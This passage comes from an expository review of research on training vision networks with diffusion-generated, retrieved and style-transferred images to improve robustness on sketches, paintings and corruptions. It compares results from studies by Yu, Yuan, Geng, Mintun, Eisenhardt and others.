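Next, Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate 600 descriptions of each class in different contexts, each specifying the foreground, background, lighting and camera angle. They put "a photograph of" in front of each description to make a context prompt. For style prompts, they replaced "photograph" with one of 60 art styles, which also came from the language model. A context prompt might describe a photograph of a goldfish in a garden pond, and the style prompt might describe an embroidery of the same scene.

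The generator used a low guidance scale, the setting that controls how strictly it follows its prompt. Strict guidance made the pictures too similar, while very loose guidance made them worse. Each training batch was half real photographs and half generated images, and errors on generated images counted 0.6 times as much as errors on real ones.

For the ResNets, Yu and colleagues also used separate batch normalization layers for real and generated images, with all other weights shared. Batch normalization rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and keeps running averages of these values for test time. If a batch mixes photographs with embroideries, the averages fit neither well. With separate layers, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 78.3% to 78.9%.

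The table compares networks trained on real images alone with networks trained on both real and generated images. The ResNets and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, used 7.2 million generated images, and the large transformer DeiT-L used 2.4 million. Each pair of numbers gives accuracy without the generated images, then with them.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
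|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 79.3 | 25.0 → 32.6 | 24.6 → 30.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.3 → 81.1 | 30.0 → 33.6 | 28.3 → 32.5 |
| DeiT-S | 79.0 → 81.3 | 28.5 → 42.3 | 27.9 → 39.7 |
| DeiT-L | 82.2 → 83.5 | 39.9 → 50.0 | 37.2 → 46.5 |

ResNet-50 gained 7.55 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.77 on ImageNet-R. Unlike SIN, the generated images also improved accuracy on photographs. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored far below the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported on ImageNet-R, perhaps because it had to choose from all 1,000 labels instead of 200. The gains in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

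The transformers gained about 10 to 14 points on sketches, more than any of the ResNets. They have no batch normalization, so real and generated images pass through the same layers, which might help what they learn from generated sketches carry over to real ones. But they also trained for more than twice as many epochs as the ResNets, and Yu and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the larger gain.

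### How much comes from the styles

The 60 styles include sketch, charcoal drawing, cartoon, origami, tattoo and graffiti, several of which were also search terms for ImageNet-R. The language model listed many of the test domains without being given them. The styles also include less likely media such as macramé, beadwork and holograms, so the generated images match many of the test domains and cover a broader range of styles.

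Yu and colleagues separated the effect of the styles from the effect of having more images by training ResNet-50 with 2.4 million images generated from context prompts, style prompts, or an equal mixture of the two.

| Generated images | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.74 | 25.01 | 24.55 |
| 2.4 million, context prompts | 78.17 | 27.71 | 26.91 |
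| 2.4 million, style prompts | 77.95 | 30.41 | 29.67 |
| 1.2 million of each | 78.51 | 30.32 | 29.45 |

Style prompts added 5.4 points on sketches and 5.1 on ImageNet-R. Context prompts, which ask for photographs instead of renditions, added about half as much, 2.7 and 2.4 points.

Much of that half may reflect a better network overall. Without generated images, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised accuracy by 2.3 points on ImageNet, 2.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.5 on ImageNet-R. At that rate, the 1.4 points that context prompts added on ImageNet would predict gains of about 1.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.6 on ImageNet-R, or two thirds of what they actually added. For style prompts, the same calculation accounts for little more than a quarter of the gain. This is a rough version of effective robustness based on only two networks, but it suggests that most of the gain specific to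 renditions came from the styles. Some of the remaining gain from context prompts could come from pictures that looked like illustrations despite the request for a photograph, an error Chen and colleagues described.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Yu and colleagues report 78.5% on ImageNet for the equal mixture in this table but 78.9% in their test of batch normalization, apparently with the same amount of data. The advantage of style prompts on renditions is much larger than this 0.4-point gap, at 2.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.8 on ImageNet-R.

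More generated images brought further but smaller gains. Tripling the mixture to 7.2 million images raised accuracy by 2.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.9 points on ImageNet-R.

### Twenty photographs per class

Li and colleagues tested five diffusion methods where real data were scarce. They took 20 photographs for each of DomainNet's 345 classes, 6,900 in all, and generated five images from each photograph. For this test they changed the prompts to name the domains, as in "a painting image of a dog". They then tested the resulting classifiers on new photographs and on the other domains.

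The methods differ in how much they change the photograph. DiffuseMix edits it, joins part of the edited version to part of the original, and blends in a fractal pattern. Real Guidance uses plain SDEdit. GIF also uses SDEdit but adjusts the starting noise to make the results more varied and informative. Diff-Aug first fine-tunes the generator on the photographs. Diff-Mix uses the same fine-tuned generator but starts with a photograph of one class and a prompt for another, so a dog may replace a boat while the sea remains. The table leaves out quick drawings, on which no method scored much above 5%.

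| Training | Photographs (%) | Clip art (%) | Infographics (%) | Paintings (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 24.5 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| DiffuseMix | 32.4 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Real Guidance | 42.1 | 22.4 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| GIF | 46.8 | 26.8 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Diff-Aug | 48.9 | 26.9 | 8.1 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| Diff-Mix | 49.7 | 31.6 | 11.0 | 24.7 | 24.9 |

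Diff-Mix increased accuracy on sketches from 2.3% to 24.9%. Li and colleagues took such gains as a sign that diffusion augmentation helps even with domains unseen in training. The classifier's training set had no real images from these domains, but the prompts named each domain and the generator could already produce most of these styles. Li and colleagues suggested that clip art, paintings and sketches improved most because the generator had learned those styles better.

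Accuracy on photographs also doubled, so part of the improvement on renditions comes from having enough data to learn the classes. Diff-Aug and Diff-Mix are less than a point apart on photographs, so comparing them roughly controls for this. Diff-Mix is ahead by 10 points on sketches and 4 on paintings. Both methods used the same generator and the same named domains, so neither general accuracy nor the list of styles explains the difference. Diff-Mix starts from a photograph of another class, which forces the generator to redraw the object and makes the background a poor clue to the label. Either of these effects, neither of which is a change of texture, could be responsible.

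## How much of the gain comes from the generator's own training images

Much of the gain from training classifiers on generated renditions may come from real renditions in the generator's own training data. If so, the classifiers improve because their training data covers the same kinds of images as the test set, and the gain doesn't show that a network can learn to recognise renditions without training on any.

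### From web images to the classifier

Yuan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they say was trained on LAION-Aesthetics. This set contains the images with high aesthetic scores from LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned web images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) also describes an earlier stage, in which version 1.1 was trained on all of LAION-2B, two billion captioned images, before further training on high-quality subsets produced versions 1.3 and 1.5.

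The captions work much like labels. If someone posts a drawing with the caption "pencil sketch of an elephant", the caption gives both the class and the style. The generator learns to connect those words with the drawing. A researcher later uses similar words to generate a new drawing and trains the classifier on it with the label "elephant".

Renditions are common in such data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give a lower bound of 7.9% for LAION-400M and a looser estimate of 13.9%. If LAION-2B has a similar share, even the lower figure means nearly 160 million renditions. Removing stray photographs from the rendition test sets slightly widened the gap between their CLIP models. The model trained only on natural images then reached 17.8% accuracy, and the one trained on a random sample reached 39.6%. The relative loss was about the same at every scale they tried, from 4 million to 57 million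 training images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the natural-only model was roughly 40% as accurate as the other.

A generator could also pass on copies of the test images. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing training and test images using features from a pretrained ResNet-50, and found no duplicates when they inspected the most similar pairs. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain, but a classifier can benefit from thousands of other elephant sketches even if none of them are in the test set.

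### Fetching real renditions instead

If the generator mainly passes on what was in its training images, a researcher could skip it and train the classifier on those images directly. Yuan and colleagues tested this retrieval baseline using a public search service for LAION-5B that finds images by comparing their CLIP embeddings with that of a text query. They searched with the same minimal prompts they had given Stable Diffusion, such as "a sketch of an elephant", and added the retrieved images to the classifier's training set, labeled with the class named in the prompt.

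The table compares the two sources for ResNet-50. Except in the second column, the figures are averages over classifiers trained on each domain in turn and tested on the others.

| Added images | PACS (%) | PACS, from photographs (%) | OfficeHome (%) | NICO++ (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 48.8 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Generated from a prompt alone | 83.7 | 72.9 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 |
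| Retrieved with the same prompt | 82.9 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 |

For a network trained on PACS photographs, retrieved images added 27.5 points and generated ones added 24.1. Retrieval also did better with ResNet-18, at 75.5% against 71.3% for generation, and on OfficeHome, where it led by 2.5 points. Real renditions from the web are therefore enough to produce the whole gain on PACS. This leaves little need for another explanation of why generated images help, although it doesn't prove that they work for the same reason.

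On DomainNet, generation beat retrieval by almost 10 points. Yuan and colleagues suggested that retrieval did well on PACS and OfficeHome because Stable Diffusion's training data contains many images of their classes and domains, and these images are fairly easy to find. DomainNet has 345 classes, so retrieval has to search for many more combinations of class and domain and has more chances to fetch the wrong object.

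The DomainNet average is also a poor guide to networks trained on photographs. When the source was quick drawings, generated images raised accuracy from 6.9% to 48.4%, and this source alone accounts for almost 7 points of the 15.5-point average gain. Yuan and colleagues report only the average for retrieval on DomainNet, so it isn't clear which method was better when the source was photographs.

Retrieved images also raised the shape-bias score about as much as generated ones. In the experiment with materials such as stained glass and marble, ResNet-18 scored 48.1% with retrieved pictures and 48.8% with pictures generated from prompts. This is consistent with the shape explanation, since real renditions also separate texture from class. But it means that training on generated renditions can raise the score without the generator adding anything that real renditions would not have supplied.

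Yuan and colleagues concluded that retrieval does worse than most generative methods at removing misleading cues, but their results show this clearly for only one of the three cues they tested. Retrieval ranked second on texture and backgrounds, behind generation from prompts alone, and the two were nearly equal on backgrounds. Retrieval did much worse on a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour was correlated with gender. When the researchers reversed the correlation in the test images, accuracy fell by 22.3 points after ordinary training, 20.7 after retrieval and 8.8 after generation from prompts.

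### A more controlled comparison

Geng and colleagues asked whether a generator provides anything useful beyond what is already in its training data. Earlier studies had compared generated images targeted at a particular task with general web images, so some of the apparent advantage could have come from the targeting. Geng and colleagues targeted both the generated and the real images at the same task.

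Their starting point was the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the facts a classifier needs to learn, *D* the web images and *S* the generated ones. If *S* depends on *Y* only through *D*, then

*I*(*Y*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *D*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Generated images therefore can't contain more about the world than the images behind them. This doesn't settle which would make better training data, because a classifier trains on a small selection of *D* and might learn more easily from a well-chosen *S*. The condition also holds only approximately. Stable Diffusion reads its prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI trained on other data, and the prompts themselves carry information.

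The comparison covered five tasks: the 1,000 ImageNet classes, kinds of texture, aircraft models, car models and flower species. For the generated sets, a language model wrote captions containing each class name, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned them into pictures. For the retrieved sets, Geng and colleagues searched LAION-2B once for captions containing the class name and once by CLIP similarity, then kept the results of whichever search worked better on validation images. They removed matches to the test images, then filtered the generated and retrieved sets separately, keeping the 30% of images in each class with the highest CLIP similarity to the class name.

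They fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on one set or the other and measured accuracy in two ways. For zero-shot accuracy, they tested the fine-tuned model without further training. For linear probing, they froze the encoder and trained a new final layer on the benchmark's own training images, which tests whether the encoder's features are useful for the task. They ran each main comparison with at least three random seeds.

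Retrieved images matched or beat an equal number of generated ones on every task. The table shows linear-probing accuracy for aircraft, the task where generated images helped most.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on aircraft (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7 |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7 |
| 500,000 generated | about 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

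Matching 15,000 retrieved images took about 33 times as many generated ones, and even then zero-shot accuracy was only 28.9%, compared with 39.5% for the retrieved images. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set gave worse results than using the retrieved set alone. On textures, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but using more reduced it again. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, generated images sometimes lowered zero-shot accuracy below that of the original CLIP model.

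This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that generated images improved a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The results probably differ because the CLIP encoder had already trained on LAION-2B, which contains the kinds of image that Stable Diffusion learned from. Yu and colleagues' network had trained only on ImageNet, so even a flawed copy of web data could teach it something new.

### Why the generated images did worse

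Geng and colleagues noticed blurred edges and wrong details in the generated pictures. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. Some pictures labelled "flute" were plainly not flutes, yet CLIP scored them above the cut-off for retrieved flutes, so CLIP filtering can't reliably remove such errors.

To separate the effect of blur from that of wrong content, they passed the retrieved photographs through SDEdit, which at moderate strengths adds Stable Diffusion's typical flaws but leaves the plane recognizable, with its engines in place. Any amount of this alteration reduced accuracy on aircraft, while ImageNet accuracy changed little up to a strength of 0.5. At that strength, the altered photographs still worked much better than pictures generated from captions, so wrong content must also have contributed to the gap.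 Even more strongly altered photographs still did better than the generated pictures on aircraft, perhaps because they kept the original composition.

Generated images still did worse than retrieved ones when they came from Stable Diffusion 1.1 or 1.3, or when the captions of the retrieved photographs were used as prompts.

These flaws should matter less for renditions of broad classes. A sketch of a dog can have blurred lines and the wrong number of toes and still be a useful example of a dog, which may be why generation came close to retrieval on PACS. The flaws should matter more for ImageNet's dog breeds, which, like aircraft models, differ in small details. But Geng and colleagues measured accuracy only on each task's ordinary test images and left robustness to future work, so their results don't show whether generated or retrieved images are better for recognising renditions of ImageNet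 classes.

They also acknowledge that they fine-tuned only CLIP models and studied only Stable Diffusion, the one modern text-to-image model whose training data was public at the time. Retrieval is impossible when a company keeps the data secret or privacy rules forbid its use, and generated images may then be the only way to benefit from it. Storage can also rule out retrieval. Yuan and colleagues put the searchable collection at over 200 terabytes and their copy of Stable Diffusion at about 8 gigabytes.

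A generator can also draw on real images that the retrieval pool lacks. Geng and colleagues describe an earlier medical study in which researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on real medical images. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's output did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION, but the extra real images used for fine-tuning may well be the reason.

### Known styles and unfamiliar classes

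A defender of generated images could reply that a generator does more than reproduce its training data. Suppose those data contain embroidered flowers and photographs of goldfish, but no embroidered goldfish. If the generator can draw one, it provides an example that no search of the data would find. The coverage explanation would still apply, because the generator learned the look of embroidery from real examples, but it would have extended that coverage to a new class.

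Yuan and colleagues tested this informally. They generated pictures from prompts such as "A blue peacock cooking bacon in the kitchen" and "A clock in the rain", then searched LAION-5B for matching images and found none, even after rewording the queries. They acknowledge that the collection is too large for this to prove such images are missing. Billions of web images very likely include a clock in the rain, so the failure to find one may reflect the limits of the search service rather than the generator's ability to produce new images. The prompts also put objects in unusual settings, which is different from drawing a class in a new style.

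Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-drawn shapes, so they controlled all the training images. They withheld some combinations of properties, then asked the models to draw them. In one set of experiments, the models learned to draw 4 or 8 shapes in 8 or 16 colours from about 15,000 images. They drew about 40% of the withheld combinations correctly when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and all of them when the average was six or more. For a fixed number of images, adding new combinations helped more than adding examples of the same ones.

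By analogy, a generator that has seen elephants as photographs, cartoons, etchings and toys should manage an embroidered elephant, but it may fail with a class it has seen only in photographs. Colour is easy to recombine with shape because it doesn't affect the outline. When Sethi and colleagues varied size and shape together and trained on a quarter of the combinations, the models drew the right shape in only 34% of withheld cases, compared with 93% when colour and shape varied. Artistic styles often change an object's contours, so style and class may be harder to recombine than colour and shape.

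The same models did poorly outside the range of their training data. After training on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with radii of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. A much larger network did no better. If this carries over to art, a generator could combine familiar styles and classes but would struggle to produce a style it had never seen. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to natural images, and none of their experiments involved artistic styles.

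Stable Diffusion has shown a similar weakness with unfamiliar kinds of image. Yuan and colleagues gave it four example images each of stained tissue, cells under a microscope and wheat fields seen from an unusual angle. It learned a new prompt word for each look, but then produced images that were unrealistic or showed the wrong plants. These were single demonstrations with no accuracy figures.

It is also unclear how often generators need to recombine anything to help with the standard tests. ImageNet-Sketch came from a web search, so sketches of most ImageNet classes were already online, and Stable Diffusion was probably trained on many similar sketches. Recombination is more likely to matter for rarer media, such as the macramé and beadwork among Yu and colleagues' 60 styles, but the usual test sets contain few images in these media.

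### A generator trained without renditions

The most direct test would be to train two generators that differ only in whether they have seen renditions. One would train on the 57 million natural images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected from LAION, and the other on an equally large random sample. Both would receive the same style prompts, and their pictures would go to identical classifiers trained on ImageNet. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues ran this experiment, since they used existing versions of Stable Diffusion.

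In Yu and colleagues' experiments, style prompts added 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and prompts for photographs added 2.7. If real renditions in the generator's training data account for the difference, style prompts given to the natural-only generator should add little more than 2.7 points. If they don't, and the generator still varies its textures, the gain should stay closer to 5.4.

Removing all renditions from the generator's training would be difficult. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set their filter to a precision of 98%, so about a million of the 57 million images may not be clear photographs. Stable Diffusion's text encoder would also need replacing, because it comes from a CLIP model trained on captioned web images. The network that compresses the images would need replacing too if it was trained on art.

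A variation would test whether the generator can combine a style and a class that never appear together in its training data. The researcher would remove the sketches of half the classes from that data, then measure the classifier's gain on real sketches of both halves. An equal gain would show that the generator had carried the sketch style over to new classes, while a gain only on the classes with sketches would show that it was passing on particular examples.

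L2D, one of the earlier augmentations in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, learns its generator only from the classifier's training photographs, so it comes close to a generator trained without renditions. On PACS, L2D did at least as well as Stable Diffusion on sketches but much worse on cartoons. The comparison is loose because L2D works differently from a text-to-image model, but it suggests that removing renditions from a generator's training data would hurt performance more on cartoons than on sketches.

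## Whether the added styles must resemble the test images

Generated renditions look like the test images because the generator learned from real sketches and paintings. Random filters and DeepAugment's damaged networks also help, although the pictures they produce look like no particular kind of art. A measure of resemblance makes it easier to tell whether the benefit comes from matching the test images or from broad coverage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed one for image corruptions such as noise and blur.

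### A distance between augmentations and corruptions

A corruption left out of training may still be familiar to the network. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with motion blur, which none of their augmentations included. Geometric changes such as shifting the image helped considerably, but colour changes did not. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of a photograph, and overlaid shifted copies look blurred.

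To measure this kind of resemblance, they passed photographs through a network trained with only ordinary augmentation and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer, *h*(*x*). They described a transformation *t* by how far it moves those activations on average:

*f*(*t*) = average over photographs *x* of [*h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*)]

Two transformations are similar if they move the activations by a similar amount in a similar direction. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme *A* and a corruption *C* is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest single augmentation:

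*d*(*A*, *C*) = min over *a* in *A* of ‖*f*(*a*) − *f̄*(*C*)‖

Here *f̄*(*C*) is the average of *f* over random instances of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues used 100 photographs, 100 instances of each corruption and 100,000 random augmentations from each scheme.

As an invented example, suppose the layer has only two activations and a corruption moves them by (4, 0) on average. A scheme has three augmentations, which move the activations by (4, 1), (−3, 2) and (0, −5). Their distances from the corruption are 1, 7.3 and 6.4, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three augmentations is 3.7 from the corruption. A measure based on averages would penalise the scheme for its two dissimilar augmentations, although they may do no harm.

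Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum because networks seem to need very few relevant examples. They trained on a mixture of images with motion blur and images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero.

They then built 512 augmentation schemes from every combination of nine basic operations, trained a network with each, and compared its error on 15 corruptions with the minimal sample distance. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.27 for changes in brightness. Augmentations closer to a corruption therefore usually gave lower error on it.

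Mintun and colleagues also took a network trained without the augmentations and only recomputed its batch normalization averages on augmented images. The correlations between distance and error were weaker but still strong. The network's weights had not changed, so a new ability to recognise shapes can't explain this result.

These findings blur the distinction between matching and broad coverage. A more varied set of augmentations is more likely to include one that resembles a given corruption, so breadth may work by producing occasional matches. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues sorted 100,000 AugMix transformations by their distance from the test corruptions. Training on only about 100 of the closest ones improved accuracy over full AugMix by at most about one point, while training on the most distant ones reduced it by about five points, so having some close matches mattered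 much more than seeing them often.

### Corruptions chosen to be different

If an augmentation helps because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions it does not resemble. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that an ordinarily trained network had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50 and how much each augmentation reduces them compared with ordinary training. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of conventional operations, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

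| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | Error on dissimilar corruptions (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on dissimilar corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
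| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation helped less on the dissimilar corruptions. Patch Gaussian, the narrowest, lost almost all of its benefit, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of theirs. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the dissimilar corruptions were probably not just harder. The averages also combine very different results for individual corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about 2 points on a corruption called inverse sparkles.

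SIN lost two thirds of its benefit, but this is harder to interpret. Mintun and colleagues note that their distance measure does not cover an algorithm as complicated as style transfer, and that stylized images look unlike any of the corruptions. They suggest that SIN mostly helps with corruptions of fine detail, which are less common in the new set.

All of these tests use photographs. Corrupting a photograph leaves most of the object's form unchanged, whereas a cartoonist redraws both its surface and its outline. Given these results, resemblance in texture and colour probably matters for renditions too, but Mintun and colleagues did not measure how far any augmentation is from a real sketch or painting.

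### Fifteen styles or ten thousand

Style transfer lets researchers vary the number and kind of styles directly. Eisenhardt and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*. They trained segmentation networks on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested them on real street images from the BDD100K, Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas datasets.

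They scored the networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU) across 19 classes. If a network marks 80 of a car's 100 pixels and 20 pixels of road as "car", the predicted and true areas share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the score for cars is 80 / 120, or 67%.

They first trained a ResNet-18 on game images, each given one style from a pool of 15 paintings. This improved on training with unaltered images, but random changes to colour and contrast did about as well. They then added variation in two ways, either making three stylized versions of each image from the same 15 paintings or making one version with a style drawn from 10,000 paintings. Both helped. The larger pool helped more, even though it produced only a third as many stylized images, so the amount of data does not explain its advantage.

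Training with 10,000 styles gave an average mIoU of 32.45%, compared with 23.12% in the first row of the ablation table, where all the components of the final method are switched off. That row probably represents training on unaltered game images, because its network scored 31.9% on Mapillary Vistas and only 17.1% on BDD100K. A ResNet-101 trained on unaltered images had a similar imbalance, at 37.9% and 24.8%, whereas the ResNet-18 trained with 10,000 styles scored 34.5% and 29.0%. The difference of 9.3 points in the averages therefore probably measures the benefit of stylization as a whole, and only part of it comes from increasing the number of styles from 15 to 10,000.

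Peng, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Global and Local Texture Randomization for Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation*, used 15 paintings and measured the texture complexity of each as the share of pixels where the image changes sharply. Paintings with a share between 0.55 and 0.65 worked best, and the style of painting made little difference at a given complexity. Very simple paintings did not replace the original texture properly, and very complex ones obscured the objects.

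Eisenhardt and colleagues divided the paintings by complexity, at 0.5 and 0.75, and drew 10,000 styles from each group. The mIoU was 32.10% with low complexity, 32.17% with medium and 32.21% with high. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was up to 0.94 points. They suggest that the effects of individual paintings average out in a large pool. But each pool contained only one level of complexity, so averaging within it wouldn't remove an effect of complexity. More likely, 10,000 paintings vary enough in other ways that complexity doesn't matter, which would support the broad coverage explanation.

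The advantage of a large pool also depends on the rest of the training. Eisenhardt and colleagues' final method combines 10,000 styles with several stylized versions of each image, some unaltered images, and colour distortion. With a ResNet-50 it reached 39.5%, compared with 35.2% for Peng and colleagues' method. With a ResNet-101 the scores were closer, at 41.4% and 40.8%, and Peng and colleagues' method did better on BDD100K. Their method uses only 15 paintings but also restyles parts of images and penalises inconsistent predictions, so a more elaborate training procedure can apparently make up for a small pool.

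### Paintings or styles from the test images

If added styles help by making the training images resemble the test images, styles taken from the test domain should work best. Eisenhardt and colleagues tested this by giving the game images the styles of street photographs from the test datasets (BDD100K, Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas), used singly or together. They also tried styles from other game images. Painting styles gave a higher average mIoU on real streets than any of these, although game styles came close.

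*Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency (2019)* had taken the opposite approach to the same kind of problem, giving synthetic images the styles of photographs from randomly chosen ImageNet categories. It offers two possible reasons for the gain, the larger training set and the styles' closeness to real images. Eisenhardt and colleagues' comparison casts doubt on the second reason, since styles even closer to the test images did worse than paintings.

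Their result is good evidence that a breadth of styles matters more than resemblance to the test images, but the experiment varied resemblance only in colour and texture. AdaIN copies the means and variances of channels. A game image in the style of a Cityscapes photograph gets approximately the right colours and textures, but its cars, buildings and layout still come from the game. The experiment therefore can't show whether matching the shapes in the test images would help. Street photographs resemble one another more than paintings do, so changing the source of the styles also changed their variety.

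Another limitation is that the test images are photographs, and the networks had already been trained on more than a million real photographs from ImageNet. That may have left little for photographic styles to add. By contrast, an ImageNet classifier tested on paintings lacks training on real brushwork. The comparison also used a single small network, with three runs for each source of styles.

Making synthetic training images less like the original photographs can improve a classifier. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel and colleagues measured how far synthetic images were from the originals using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of features in two sets of images. On CIFAR-100, restyling 40% of the synthetic images with paintings raised the FID from 3.3 to 9.6, and restyling half of them raised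 it to 13.1, yet accuracy and robustness to corruptions peaked at these two settings.

In *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training*, Salehi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make artificial images more realistic by generating fractals and giving them the styles of about 7,000 real photographs. This reduced a related distance to ImageNet from 0.162 to 0.120. It also raised the similarity between the attention maps of autoencoders trained on the fractals and those of an autoencoder trained on ImageNet photographs, from 0.55 to 0.68. The comparison was with unstylized fractals, so the improvement does not establish that the styles had to be photographic; paintings might have helped as well.

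### Styles from other domains in PACS

PACS is a better test for renditions because its test domains include art, cartoons and sketches. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (Somavarapu, Ma and Kira, 2020) trained a ResNet-18 on three of the four domains and restyled a tenth of the training images with AdaIN. The styles came from the image's own domain, from the other training domains, or from the Painter by Numbers collection. The table gives accuracy on the held-out domain, averaged over three runs.

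| Source of styles | Art (%) | Cartoons (%) | Sketches (%) | Average, including photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 80.81 | 78.85 | 77.83 | 83.49 |
| Other training domains | 83.17 | 78.90 | 79.87 | 84.55 |
| Paintings | 84.60 | 78.81 | 78.90 | 84.64 |

On average, the source of the styles hardly mattered, and tens of thousands of extra paintings worked no better than the few thousand images already in the training set. The exception was art, where paintings did almost 4 points better than styles from the same domain, as expected if added styles help by supplying missing coverage.

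Somavarapu and colleagues also restricted the pool to one or two of the other training domains, and here resemblance made a clear difference. With sketches as the test domain, accuracy was 79.6% to 80.7% whenever the pool included cartoons and 74.0% to 75.4% when it did not. Cartoons alone worked better than photographs and paintings together, although the combined pool should be more varied. Cartoons have dark outlines and flat areas, so they look more like sketches than photographs or paintings do. With art as the test domain, photographs helped in a similar way, and accuracy was 82.3% to 83.3% with them in the pool and 78.2% to 79.8% without them. Photographs share shading and a wide range of colours with many paintings.

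Styles unlike the sketches still helped somewhat. Accuracy on sketches was 71.9% without stylization, and photographic and painted styles raised it by 2 to 3.5 points, compared with about 8 for cartoons. However, images took styles only from domains other than their own, so a cartoon-only pool presumably left the cartoons unaltered. Changing the pool therefore also changed which images got a new style, and this may account for some of the differences.

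In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) also avoided outside artwork, taking styles from other images in the same training batch. A ResNet-18's average accuracy on PACS rose from 78.5% to 84.3%. The largest gain was on sketches, from 67.0% to 81.6%, even though no style came from a sketch. On VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections, the same technique barely changed an AlexNet's average accuracy, which went from 72.5% to 72.3%. Cappio Borlino and colleagues attributed this to the VLCS domains differing in camera, lighting and viewpoint rather than style.

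Artwork can also influence the augmented images through AdaIN's decoder, which Huang and Belongie trained on paintings. Cappio Borlino and colleagues trained their own decoder on the PACS training domains. Using AlexNet, they got an average accuracy of 77.3% with their decoder and 78.1% with the original, a difference within the variation between runs. Somavarapu and colleagues found a larger effect on art, where accuracy fell from 83.2% to 80.3% with a decoder trained without paintings. But accuracy also fell by more than a point when they retrained the decoder with paintings, so the lack of paintings probably explains only part of the drop.

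In all of these PACS experiments, the classifier also trained on real, labelled renditions from at least two domains. A cartoon style applied to a photograph therefore added to what the network was already learning from real cartoons. For a network trained only on photographs, the choice of styles might matter more, or almost any new texture might help.

### Methods with and without art

The ImageNet-R comparison avoids that problem because the networks were trained almost entirely on photographs. DeepAugment uses no artwork, yet networks trained with it had a slightly lower error rate on renditions than networks trained with style transfer from paintings. If a training image had to look like art to help, DeepAugment should have done much worse.

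However, the two methods differ in more than their use of art. DeepAugment added two distorted copies of every photograph, while SIN has only one stylized copy of each. Mao and colleagues' rerun ruled out extra training steps as the reason for DeepAugment's result, but not its greater number of distinct images. DeepAugment can also bend or blur contours, which AdaIN mostly preserves, so it might make up for its lack of painted textures by covering some of the variation in shape.

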